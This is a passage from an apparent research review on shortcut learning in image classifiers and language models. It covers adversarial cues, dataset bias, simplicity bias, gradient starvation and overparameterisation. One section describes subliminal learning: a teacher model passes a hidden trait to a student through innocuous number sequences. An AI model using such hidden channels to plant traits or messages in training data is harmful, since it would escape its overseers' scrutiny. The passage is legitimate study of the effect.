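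Later tests also weaken a companion result from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues had reduced training pictures to robust patterns and found that a network trained on them in the ordinary way resisted adversarial changes quite well. When Li and colleagues repeated this with a stronger attack and a different limit on the changes, accuracy under attack was only about 12%. Removing non-robust features from the data in this way is apparently not enough to make a network robust, so some of the vulnerability must come from the network or its training.

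### Confident answers from a few pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues tested how much they could remove from a picture, rather than adding to it as adversarial examples do. They started with a CIFAR-10 picture of 1,024 pixels and repeatedly blanked out the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. They kept the last 5%, about 51 pixels, in their original colours and set the rest to zero.

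A ResNet18, a smaller relative of the ResNet50, correctly classified 95.2% of full test pictures and 94.8% of these remnants. It was slightly more confident on the remnants. Four people shown 100 of the remnants got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for people on full pictures. The researchers call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people.

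Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on the remnants alone, with the true labels, and these networks reached 95.0% accuracy on the remnants of test pictures. This also worked when they used one architecture to select the pixels and trained a different one on them. They take this as evidence that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

But a trained network selected those pixels after seeing the whole picture, so the selection could give away the answer. There are so many ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024 that their positions alone could carry nearly 290 bits, while naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3. A new network might simply learn to infer the first network's classification from which pixels it selected. One of the study's results adds to this concern. When the researchers tested three networks trained on full pictures on the pixels another network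 had selected, accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 25.8% and 29.2%. If those pixels contained patterns that any network could use, accuracy should have fallen less. Carter and colleagues explain the drop differently, suggesting that CIFAR-10 contains many alternative patterns and that each network comes to rely on its own.

The control with random pixels avoids the problem, because a random selection cannot reveal the class. Networks trained on a random 5% of each image's pixels still reached 50–54% accuracy, about five times that of guessing, so a few dozen scattered pixels do contain a good deal of information about the class. Much of this may be ordinary colour, since a lot of blue suggests a ship, an aeroplane or a bird. The study did not test people on randomly chosen pixels, so it does not show how much of this information they would miss.

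On ImageNet, the network needed on average only 9% of a picture to be at least 90% confident. The pixels it needed often lay near the border, outside the object. They traced the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and came from the sky for a traffic light. People can see bamboo, so these cases are more like the backgrounds in the Waterbirds pictures than like adversarial examples.

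### Which dataset did this picture come from?

Another way to look for overlooked cues is to set a task that people have no reason to be good at. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to tell which of several research datasets a picture came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier did surprisingly well. Datasets were small then, and researchers spent the next decade building larger and more varied ones.

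Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three of these newer collections, YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both from the wider web). They trained a network on a million pictures from each and tested it on new ones, one at a time. It was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, although they could look through the labelled training pictures for as long as they liked.

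Liu and He ran several checks on what the network had learned:

- **Memorisation.** They split YFCC at random into three "datasets", which then differed only by chance. Networks could memorise which picture belonged where if there weren't too many, but they did no better than guessing on new pictures. With the real datasets, accuracy on new pictures rose as the training set grew.
- **Traces of file processing.** Datasets might differ in how strongly someone compressed the files. The researchers therefore degraded all the pictures before training. Accuracy was still 78.1% after heavy blurring, 75.1% with strong noise and 68.4% when they shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels.
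- **Network size.** A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, so the task doesn't require much capacity.

The tests with degraded pictures suggest that most of the evidence is not in fine pixel detail, and people may be able to see it. Participants in the human test noticed that DataComp had many white backgrounds and product shots, while YFCC had more people and scenery. These cues are each weak, and a network may do better than people mainly because it combines many of them and weights each one correctly. Liu and He say that the concrete form of the differences remains largely unclear.

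Where the images came from affected how accurately networks could tell the datasets apart. The researchers tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets out of six, and accuracy was above 80% in 16 of them. The other four were exactly the combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, which draw on the same archive of web pages.

Researchers have also used the test on data other than photographs of everyday objects. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists studies that applied it to datasets for reading licence plates, recognising emotions and answering questions about images, and to brain scans from 15 public datasets.

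### Traces of the camera and the file

Some of these cues are much harder for people to see. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a 2015 method in which Model and Shamir cropped every picture in several object-recognition benchmarks to a small, seemingly blank patch of background. If a classifier can identify the object from that patch alone, it must be using another cue, such as the conditions under which the photograph was taken.

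Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 networks that other researchers had already trained. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs can use for classification or search. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier to predict from the embedding how the picture had been processed. With encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, the classifier could pick the correct JPEG compression level out of six with more than 80% accuracy. It did similarly well on sharpening and resizing.

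Cameras left weaker traces. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of each picture to keep the classifier from guessing the camera from the subject. With the caption-trained encoders, the classifier still picked the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and in some cases more than 30%.

These results show only that the information is present in the embeddings, so Ramos and colleagues tested whether it affects decisions about content. They classified each test picture by finding the training pictures with the most similar embeddings and taking the most common class among them. In one condition, only training pictures of the right class had the same processing as the test picture. In another, only those of the wrong classes did. Classification improved in the first condition and worsened in the second, because the embeddings responded to processing as well as content.

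Processing would rarely match class so perfectly in real collections, and Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they created these conditions artificially. Their classification method also counts every kind of similarity between embeddings, including similarity in compression, whereas a classifier trained on varied pictures might learn to give compression little weight. Caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive, and the researchers suspect the reason is that these encoders were trained without strong random alterations of the pictures.

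### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass on a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait, and named this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the procedure with openly available models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They keep only answers made up of numbers and separators, and train a "student" on 10,000 of them. The student is a copy of the same model that never receives the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal after training, it names cats more often than before.

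The numbers must carry some trace of the teacher's preference. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found this trace mainly at "divergence tokens", the points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would produce different numbers. Training on these tokens alone preserved the effect, and leaving them out weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more probable each token became when the teacher had the preference than when it did not. In sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls, five tokens accounted for an average of 67% of the total difference.

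It is less clear why a student that copies these numbers would also develop a preference for owls. Amir Zur and colleagues hypothesize that the cause lies in the output layer, where a language model calculates the scores of tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of internal values. The model therefore can't adjust every score independently. Raising the score of "owl" may also raise that of "087", and training a student to write "087" may then raise the score of "owl".

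#### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how the student is trained. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, but many researchers use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and learns only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

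If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The number r is called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, whereas LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000. A low rank restricts the correction to a few directions, so a change that produces the right numbers may unavoidably change other behaviour too.

As the researchers raised the rank, the effect first grew and then shrank. Qwen, a model from Alibaba, expressed a preference for wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it was trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, the share was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32, 22% at rank 256 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning.

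The preference also depended on the instructions that came before the question. Qwen normally receives a short default text that states its name. Students trained with this text showed the preference much less, or not at all, when the researchers removed the text or replaced it with one about ChatGPT. Applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" produced most of the effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

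Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with Nief and colleagues about the role of LoRA. They worked with small models that had not been trained as chatbots, mainly a 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, and measured the probability the student gave to the teacher's favourite animal as the next word. The preference also transferred under full fine-tuning, even with plain gradient descent, though that needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect. Nief and colleagues could still be right about Qwen, which is more than 40 times as large, or their full fine-tuning may have used settings under which the effect doesn't appear. Tang and colleagues warn that longer training increases the transfer but makes the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

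Tang and colleagues then tested whether the teacher and student must start from the same random parameters, as Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer between models that started from different ones. They ran thousands of combinations of teacher, student and settings, and counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students had learned from numbers generated by a teacher without the preference.

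| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, another open model family | 14% | 2.5 |

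All of these counts were well above chance. But transfer between different models was usually tiny, so its strength still depends heavily on whether the models share a starting point.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the frequencies of the numbers could carry the signal on their own. They recorded how often the teacher wrote each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies, so that their order carried no information. In Pythia, these artificial sequences produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In OLMo they produced only 5–36%, and earlier studies of chat models had found that similar manipulations removed most of the effect. In Pythia at least, anyone could find much of the hidden signal by counting the numbers, but nobody would guess from the counts that the teacher liked elephants.

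### Presence in the data and use in a decision

In each of these cases, training or a simple classifier picked up statistical patterns that nobody had pointed out and that people mostly overlook. Only some of the experiments show that a network relies on such patterns when making other decisions.

Classifiers fitted to a network after its training give the weakest evidence that the network itself uses a cue. When Ramos and colleagues predict the camera from an embedding, the classifier they added uses the camera information, but the encoder's other uses might not depend on it at all. Liu and He similarly trained a network to fill in missing parts of ImageNet pictures, froze it, and added a linear classifier, which identified the dataset that other pictures came from with 76.2% accuracy. Their main result does show use, because that network had to find differences between the datasets to do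 its task. However, a network trained to recognise objects might not rely on those differences.

To show that a network uses a cue, an experimenter has to change the cue, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes. Ramos and colleagues did this with compression, and every adversarial example does it with a small pattern of pixels. Carter and colleagues showed something weaker, that a few pixels are enough for a confident answer. The network may also use the rest of the picture when it is there. Subliminal learning doesn't fit either description well. Training on the numbers changed the student, but the question about its favourite animal contains no numbers, so the student isn't using them as a cue when it answers.

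Only the experiment with fixed wrong classes put hidden and visible cues in direct conflict. During training, both the visible dog and the imperceptible change predicted the label "cat". On normal test pictures the two cues predicted different labels, and the CIFAR-10 network's answer matched the imperceptible patterns 43.7% of the time. This figure probably overstates how much ordinary networks depend on such patterns, because the researchers had made them much stronger in the training pictures than they naturally are. Even so, the network did not rely on the visible cue alone, although that cue was easy to see and predicted the training labels perfectly.

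## Why do networks prefer the easy cue to the better one?

The network trained on fixed wrong classes relied on both the visible and the invisible cue. But when one cue is much easier to extract than another, a network may not use the harder one at all, even if the harder cue is the better predictor.

### A digit on top of a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and colleagues made images by stacking a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset on top of a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class pairs a zero with a car, and every image in the other pairs a one with a truck. The digits are far easier to tell apart than the vehicles, but the photographs predict the label almost as well. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

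The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of the combined pictures, and all four reached 100% accuracy. To find out which half of each picture the networks used, the researchers shuffled one half at a time among the test pictures, so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the digits left the networks doing no better than chance, while shuffling the photographs barely changed even the numerical scores behind their answers.

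To define "easy" precisely, they also built datasets of plain numbers, in which they could count the thresholds a classifier needs. If a number is positive for one class and negative for the other, one threshold separates the classes. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, separating them takes four thresholds. When each input contained one number of the first kind and 249 of the second, a network with 2,000 hidden units relied entirely on the easy number.

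The networks relied on the easy number even when doing so lowered their accuracy. In another dataset, the easy number predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of several seven-band numbers predicted it perfectly. Networks reached 100% accuracy on test data without the easy number, but only 94–95% with it. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, so they apparently memorised most of the cases that the easy number could not predict, although the seven-band numbers would have predicted them. Combining several independently trained networks did not help, because each relied on the same easy number.

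These are extreme results from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say that researchers use such datasets because there is no general, rigorous definition of a cue, which makes the effect hard to study in natural pictures. Digits and photographs also differ in many ways, so the experiment can't show which difference makes a cue easy.

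### Separating predictivity from availability

Hermann and colleagues varied the predictivity of a cue independently of its availability, which is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. Each of their examples has a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a shortcut cue z_s and a core cue z_c:

z_s = y · μ_s + noise, z_c = y · μ_c + noise

The best guess from either cue alone is its sign, and a larger μ makes that guess right more often. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04. The noise in the two cues has a correlation of 0.6. The network never sees the cues directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

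x = α_s · z_s · w_s + α_c · z_c · w_c

where w_s and w_c are two random directions of length 1, and the amplifications α_s and α_c set the availability of each cue. Amplification adds no information, because a classifier could simply divide it out again.

After training on 3,200 examples, the researchers tested the network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two cues and measured how closely its decisions ŷ followed each one:

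reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Here n is the number of grid points. If we code the decisions as 0 and 1, a network that uses only the shortcut cue has a reliance of +1, and one that uses only the core cue has a reliance of −1. We need to subtract the optimal classifier's reliance because some use of the shortcut cue is justified whenever it adds information.

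In one setting the core cue had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut cue 0.85, but the shortcut cue had 64 times the amplification. From the means and the correlation we can calculate that the optimal classifier gives the core cue about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut cue. That classifier is right 90.7% of the time, so the shortcut cue adds less than one percentage point to the accuracy of the core cue alone. The trained networks nevertheless relied on the shortcut cue far more than the optimal classifier does, and this bias grew as the researchers added layers.

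The bias was almost absent in linear networks, whose units only add up their weighted inputs. It appeared in networks with just one hidden layer of nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero.

#### The kernel argument

The researchers explain this difference with a theory of very wide networks, whose training behaves approximately like kernel regression. In kernel regression, the output for a new input is a weighted sum over the training examples, and a fixed function, the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. For the two-cue data, the kernel of a linear network allows only one pattern of outputs. Making a cue more available changes the size of the outputs but not the pattern. The kernel of a ReLU network allows two patterns, and availability changes the mix between them. The theory predicts that such a network is more sensitive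 to the shortcut cue whenever

α_s · μ_s > α_c · μ_c

If the shortcut cue had a predictivity of 0.85 and the core cue 0.9, the shortcut cue would need only 1.24 times the amplification of the core cue for this to happen. The theory predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. The two cues differ only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, and the proof assumes one hidden layer, very little noise and a simplified kernel.

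#### Availability in pictures

In pictures, a cue's availability depends partly on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours served as the two cues, and trained a ResNet18 to predict the label. When both cues were equally predictive, the network favoured the larger shape. When one shape was four times as large as the other, the network still favoured it even if its colour was the less reliable cue.

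The researchers found the same pattern in the Waterbirds pictures. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the bird and background did not match fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on these pictures improved when the researchers enlarged the birds, blanked out patches of the background or removed its colour.

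A network's random starting parameters already make some cues more available than others. In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen, in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and fitted linear classifiers to the upper layers of untrained networks. These classifiers identified colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. The researchers next trained networks on pictures in which two of the properties predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, which was the same order as before training. (Networks trained on ordinary photographs, by contrast, often classify by texture rather than shape.)

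### Gradient starvation

Availability helps explain which cue a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the others later. The 2018 paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* proposed an explanation called gradient starvation. Once a network classifies an example confidently, that example produces almost no gradient, so little is left for learning the other cues in the example.

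We can see this in a model with two cues that always agree with the label. The model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results to get a score m, and gives the right answer the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−m). The easy cue has an amplitude of 10 and the hard cue an amplitude of 1. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent changes them at these rates:

dw_easy/dt = 10 · (1 − p)

dw_hard/dt = 1 · (1 − p)

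m = 10 · w_easy + w_hard

Both rates contain the factor 1 − p, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, whichever cue made it confident. The easy cue's weight grows ten times as fast, and each unit of that weight adds ten times as much to the score, so the easy cue always supplies 100/101 of the score. Solving the equations gives the following values of p.

| Training time | Trained and tested on both cues | Trained on both, tested on the hard cue alone | Trained and tested on the hard cue alone |
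|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 51.1% | 60.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 51.7% | 89.8% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 52.3% | 99.0% |

After 100 units of time, a model trained on the hard cue alone is 99% confident in the right answer. A model trained with the easy cue also present is only 52% confident when given the hard cue alone. The difference in amplitude between the cues is enough to cause this gap, even though the model has no built-in preference for simple rules and both cues predict the label perfectly.

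Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias in linear models like this one, but their data were different. Their cues were noisy, so one combination of weights gave the lowest loss, and a linear model could reach it with enough training. In the example above, the loss approaches zero for any ratio between the weights if they grow large enough, so the speed of learning determines the result.

#### Exceptions keep some of the gradient

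A cue with exceptions leaves more for the network to learn. In the Waterbirds pictures, the background points to the wrong bird in 240 of 4,795 cases. Suppose a model has learned to follow the background with 95% confidence. Each of the 4,555 ordinary pictures then contributes 0.05 to the gradient on the weight of the bird's shape, and each of the 240 exceptions contributes 0.95, for a total of about 228 from each group. The exceptions make up 5% of the pictures but supply half of the gradient. The whole gradient is less than a fifth of its size at the start of training, when every picture contributed 0.5. A large network can also lower its loss on the exceptions by memorising them.

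Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for the spurious cue to be learned first:

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

Here β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core cues, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious cue agrees with the label. With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the background has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the bird for the condition to hold. With α = 0.5 it can never hold. Fazla and Hashemi leave the strengths unknown, so the condition cannot predict the outcome for a new dataset. To check the order of learning, they trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and recorded its scores for whole pictures, birds alone and backgrounds alone. The scores for the backgrounds levelled off much sooner than those for the birds.

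#### A formal definition

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) turns the idea into a definition. Let s₁ be the strength of one cue and z₂ the response of the fully trained network to another. The first cue starves the second if making the first stronger weakens the response to the second:

dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

The researchers prove that this happens in very wide networks trained with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, when two cues of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in this theory mixes predictivity with availability, so we can't tell from it which of the two causes the starvation.

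Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrate the effect with points in a plane that belong to two classes. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, opening a gap just wide enough for a straight line. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Training for longer, switching to the Adam optimiser and adding dropout made no difference.

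Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large output scores, a method the researchers call spectral decoupling, did restore the curved boundary. In the model above, this penalty keeps p from getting very close to 1, so the factor 1 − p never vanishes and the harder cue keeps receiving a gradient. The researchers also note that starvation can be useful when the easy cue remains reliable in new data, because ignoring the weaker cues then protects the network from overfitting.

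### Cues that a network has learned but does not use

A network that ignores a cue may never have learned to detect it, or it may detect the cue but give it too little weight in the final decision. The last layer of a classifier adds up the features computed by earlier layers, so researchers can test for the second case by replacing only that layer.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first trained ResNet50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background agreed with the label in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

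| Background agrees with label in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The third network was trained without any birds on the wrong background, and it did badly when tested on them. On a grey background, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. It had features for recognising birds, but the background outweighed them.

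The researchers then replaced the last layer of a normally trained network with one fitted on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from all four groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that retrains the entire network with group labels. It also rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on the CelebA portraits and from 65.9% to 74.7% on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected, because the background does help on pictures from the original source.

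The Waterbirds networks had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, so the researchers also trained smaller networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half was always a zero or a one, and the lower half was another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the upper digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks misclassified every picture in the worst group, where the two halves indicated different labels. A new linear classifier trained on their final features still identified the lower half accurately if it showed a digit or clothing. For cars and trucks, it was accurate only if the upper digit had indicated the wrong label in at least 1% of the training pictures.

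The result of Shah and colleagues holds in the case they tested, where the easy cue is perfect and the alternative is much harder, but it is less general than it first seemed. We would expect this limit from gradient starvation, because even if the easy cue fails on only 1% of examples, those examples keep some gradient for the harder cue.

#### Does a successful linear classifier show that a network learned the cue?

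A cue found in a network's features may have been there before training. Hermann and Lampinen could identify colour perfectly from the features of an untrained network. Comparing the same network before and after training is therefore more informative, and sometimes shows that a cue has become harder to identify. This happened to shape in some layers when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) suggests a similar loss on a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph task, where strong simplicity bias seemed to make the network lose features present in its random starting parameters. If the earlier layers no longer pass on information about a cue, training a new last layer cannot recover it.

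Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for traces of the photographs in the weights of a small four-layer network trained on the original digit-and-photograph task. Yunis used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix responds to each. After normal training, the two strongest directions in the first layer detected the two digits and carried little signal from the photographs.

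Yunis then retrained the network from new random weights, blocking the three strongest directions each layer had used in the previous round, and repeated this for many rounds. Swapping the photographs of the two classes had almost no effect on the answers in the early rounds, but caused errors on more than 60% of the pictures in later rounds. The network could therefore learn the harder cue once enough of the digit cue was blocked.

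The features changed less than the decisions. Linear classifiers distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy using features from early-round networks and 69.3% using features from late-round networks. The second figure has an uncertainty of almost four percentage points. The method also did not work on larger image networks. Yunis suspects that these networks learned equivalent versions of the same features in directions the method had not blocked.

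### The choice of optimiser

If networks rely on the easy cue because they learn it first, changing the speed at which they learn different cues should change the result. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so a strong cue moves the weights faster than a weak one. A newer optimiser, Muon, treats the update to each weight matrix as a combination of directions and gives all of them equal size:

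SGD: G = U S Vᵀ, Muon: U Vᵀ

G is the update for one weight matrix. The columns of U and V are its directions, and S contains their sizes, which Muon discards. Muon often trains networks faster, and developers used it to train the language model DeepSeek-V4.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon in deep linear networks, where the mathematics is tractable. Gradient descent learns the cues one after another, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. If one cue is four times as strong as another, the weaker one takes four times as long. A simplified version of Muon learns both cues at the same rate from the start, and finishes the weaker one in half the time it needs for the stronger one.

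Whether Muon avoids shortcuts better than SGD can depend on how strong the shortcut is, although earlier papers argued that Muon is better. Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each MNIST picture, at a position that depended on the digit, so that either the digit or the pixel was enough to find the label. They varied the pixel's brightness and tested the network on normal digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it learned the digit, the stronger cue, first, while Muon learned both at the same time. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first, and Muon did better because it also learned the digit.

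The comparison used each network's highest accuracy at any point during training. To stop training at that point in practice, an engineer would need test pictures without the spurious cue. Still, the experiment shows that a bias towards the stronger cue can help or harm, depending on whether that cue is spurious.

Yunis found that a network trained with Muon on the digit-and-photograph task also ignored the photographs, which were the harder cue. Muon balances the directions present in an update, so it may not have helped because the photographs contributed too little to the updates, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

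Learning everything at once can also hurt generalization. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 possible format pairs. With SGD, the network learned a shared rule that also worked for the other 35 pairs. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on the rest.

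### How reliable a cue is early in training

Experimenters can also change the preference by changing the data. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 picture and varied how often the texture matched the object's class. After an initial phase of training, they tested the networks on pictures whose texture and object pointed to different classes.

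| Texture matches class in initial training | Answer follows the object | Answer follows the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% |

When the texture matched the class 50% of the time, it supplied only about 0.74 of the 3.32 bits needed to choose between ten classes, but the networks followed it more than three times as often as they followed the object. This may be partly because they had not learned the objects well. Even when the texture did not predict the class, they recognised the object less than a third of the time, which is very low for CIFAR-10. Blurring or otherwise degrading the pictures did not help as long as the texture still predicted the class.

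The benefit of starting with an unreliable texture did not last. After the initial phase, Park and colleagues kept training the networks on pictures whose texture strongly predicted the class. After one pass through these pictures, even the networks that had started with a useless texture followed it 82.7% of the time. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture on every test picture.

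## Do larger models and more data reduce reliance on shortcuts?

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, more training on pictures with a predictive texture strengthened the networks' reliance on it. A larger network or a larger dataset might reduce that reliance. A larger network can represent more complicated cues, but it can also memorise more of the exceptions to a shortcut. More data makes memorising harder, but it also helps a network learn complicated cues, some of which are spurious too.

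### Network size when rare groups count more

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of many sizes on the CelebA portraits and the Waterbirds pictures. They did not minimise the ordinary average loss. Instead they upweighted the rare groups, dividing the loss on each example by its group's share of the training data:

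(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) / p(gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the group of example i and p(gᵢ) is the share of examples in that group. The weighting makes each group contribute equally to the total. In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land, and a rule that uses only the background is wrong on half of the weighted data.

For CelebA, the researchers varied the width of a ResNet10, a small image network, from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they extracted features from each picture using a fixed network already trained to recognise objects, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of those features, and trained only a simple classifier on the combinations. The table gives the worst-group error on test pictures, with and without upweighting.

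| Training | CelebA, small | CelebA, large | Waterbirds, small | Waterbirds, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average loss | over 50% | over 50% | about 44% | about 44% |
| Rare groups upweighted | 25.6% | over 60% | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

With upweighting, the smallest CelebA network had the lowest worst-group error. As the network grew, this error more than doubled, while average error fell. On Waterbirds, the best classifier used only 90 random combinations.

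Small and large networks thus both did badly on the worst group under ordinary training, but only the small ones did much better with upweighting. The training errors suggest why. The smallest CelebA network still misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, so the heavier weights kept pushing it towards a rule that worked for that group. The large networks classified every training picture correctly, including those of blond men, but did badly on new pictures of blond men.

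### Fewer examples to memorise

A large network could learn the same rule as the small one and memorise the examples that rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues explain why it doesn't by comparing how many examples the network would have to memorise under each rule.

Their artificial dataset has 3,000 examples. Each contains 100 noisy readings of the label, which form the core cue, and 100 noisy readings of a spurious attribute that agrees with the label 90% of the time. The noise in the label readings has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the attribute readings. Averaging the 100 label readings still gives the wrong answer on about 16% of the examples, so a network that relied on the core cue would have to memorise about 480 of them. Averaging the attribute readings identifies the attribute almost perfectly, so a network that relied on the spurious cue would have to memorise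 only the 300 examples where the attribute and the label disagree.

In the experiment, small models had a worst-group error as low as 28.5%, while the error of very large ones levelled off at around 55%. If the account is right, the harm from size should disappear when the spurious rule leaves more examples to memorise, and it did. With balanced groups, the rule would leave 1,500 examples to memorise, and large models did better on the worst group than all the small ones. Large models also did best when the researchers replaced the spurious readings with noise. Making the spurious readings noisier reduced the harm from size and, beyond a certain point, reversed it.

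They prove a version of this for linear classifiers whose inputs include a large number of pure noise values. These values allow a classifier to memorise an example, because it can respond to that example's particular noise without changing its other answers. When the noise values greatly outnumber the examples, many sets of weights classify the training data perfectly, and training converges on the set with the smallest sum of squares. Every memorised example adds to that sum:

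‖w‖² using the spurious cue ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min / σ²

‖w‖² using the core cue ≥ γ₃ · n / σ²

The γs are constants, σ² is the size of the noise, n is the number of examples, and n_min is the number of exceptions to the spurious cue. If exceptions are rare enough, the spurious rule needs smaller weights, so training arrives at it. Under the theorem's conditions, the worst-group error of a sufficiently large classifier is at least two thirds, while a classifier without the noise values can stay below a quarter. But the theorem requires at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, compared with one in 20 in Waterbirds. It proves that the mechanism exists, but not how strong it is in real pictures.

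The same theory explains why upweighting stops working. Once a classifier fits every example, multiplying some of the losses by 62 does not change which perfect classifier has the smallest weights, so training reaches the same solution with or without upweighting.

This explanation requires the core cue to be noisier than the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues note that a core cue could instead be perfectly reliable but complicated, as the photographs were in the digit-and-photograph experiment. A network could use such a cue without memorising any examples, so a bias against memorising could not explain why the network ignored it. Large networks might still ignore the cue for another reason, such as gradient starvation.

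### Discarding most of the majority

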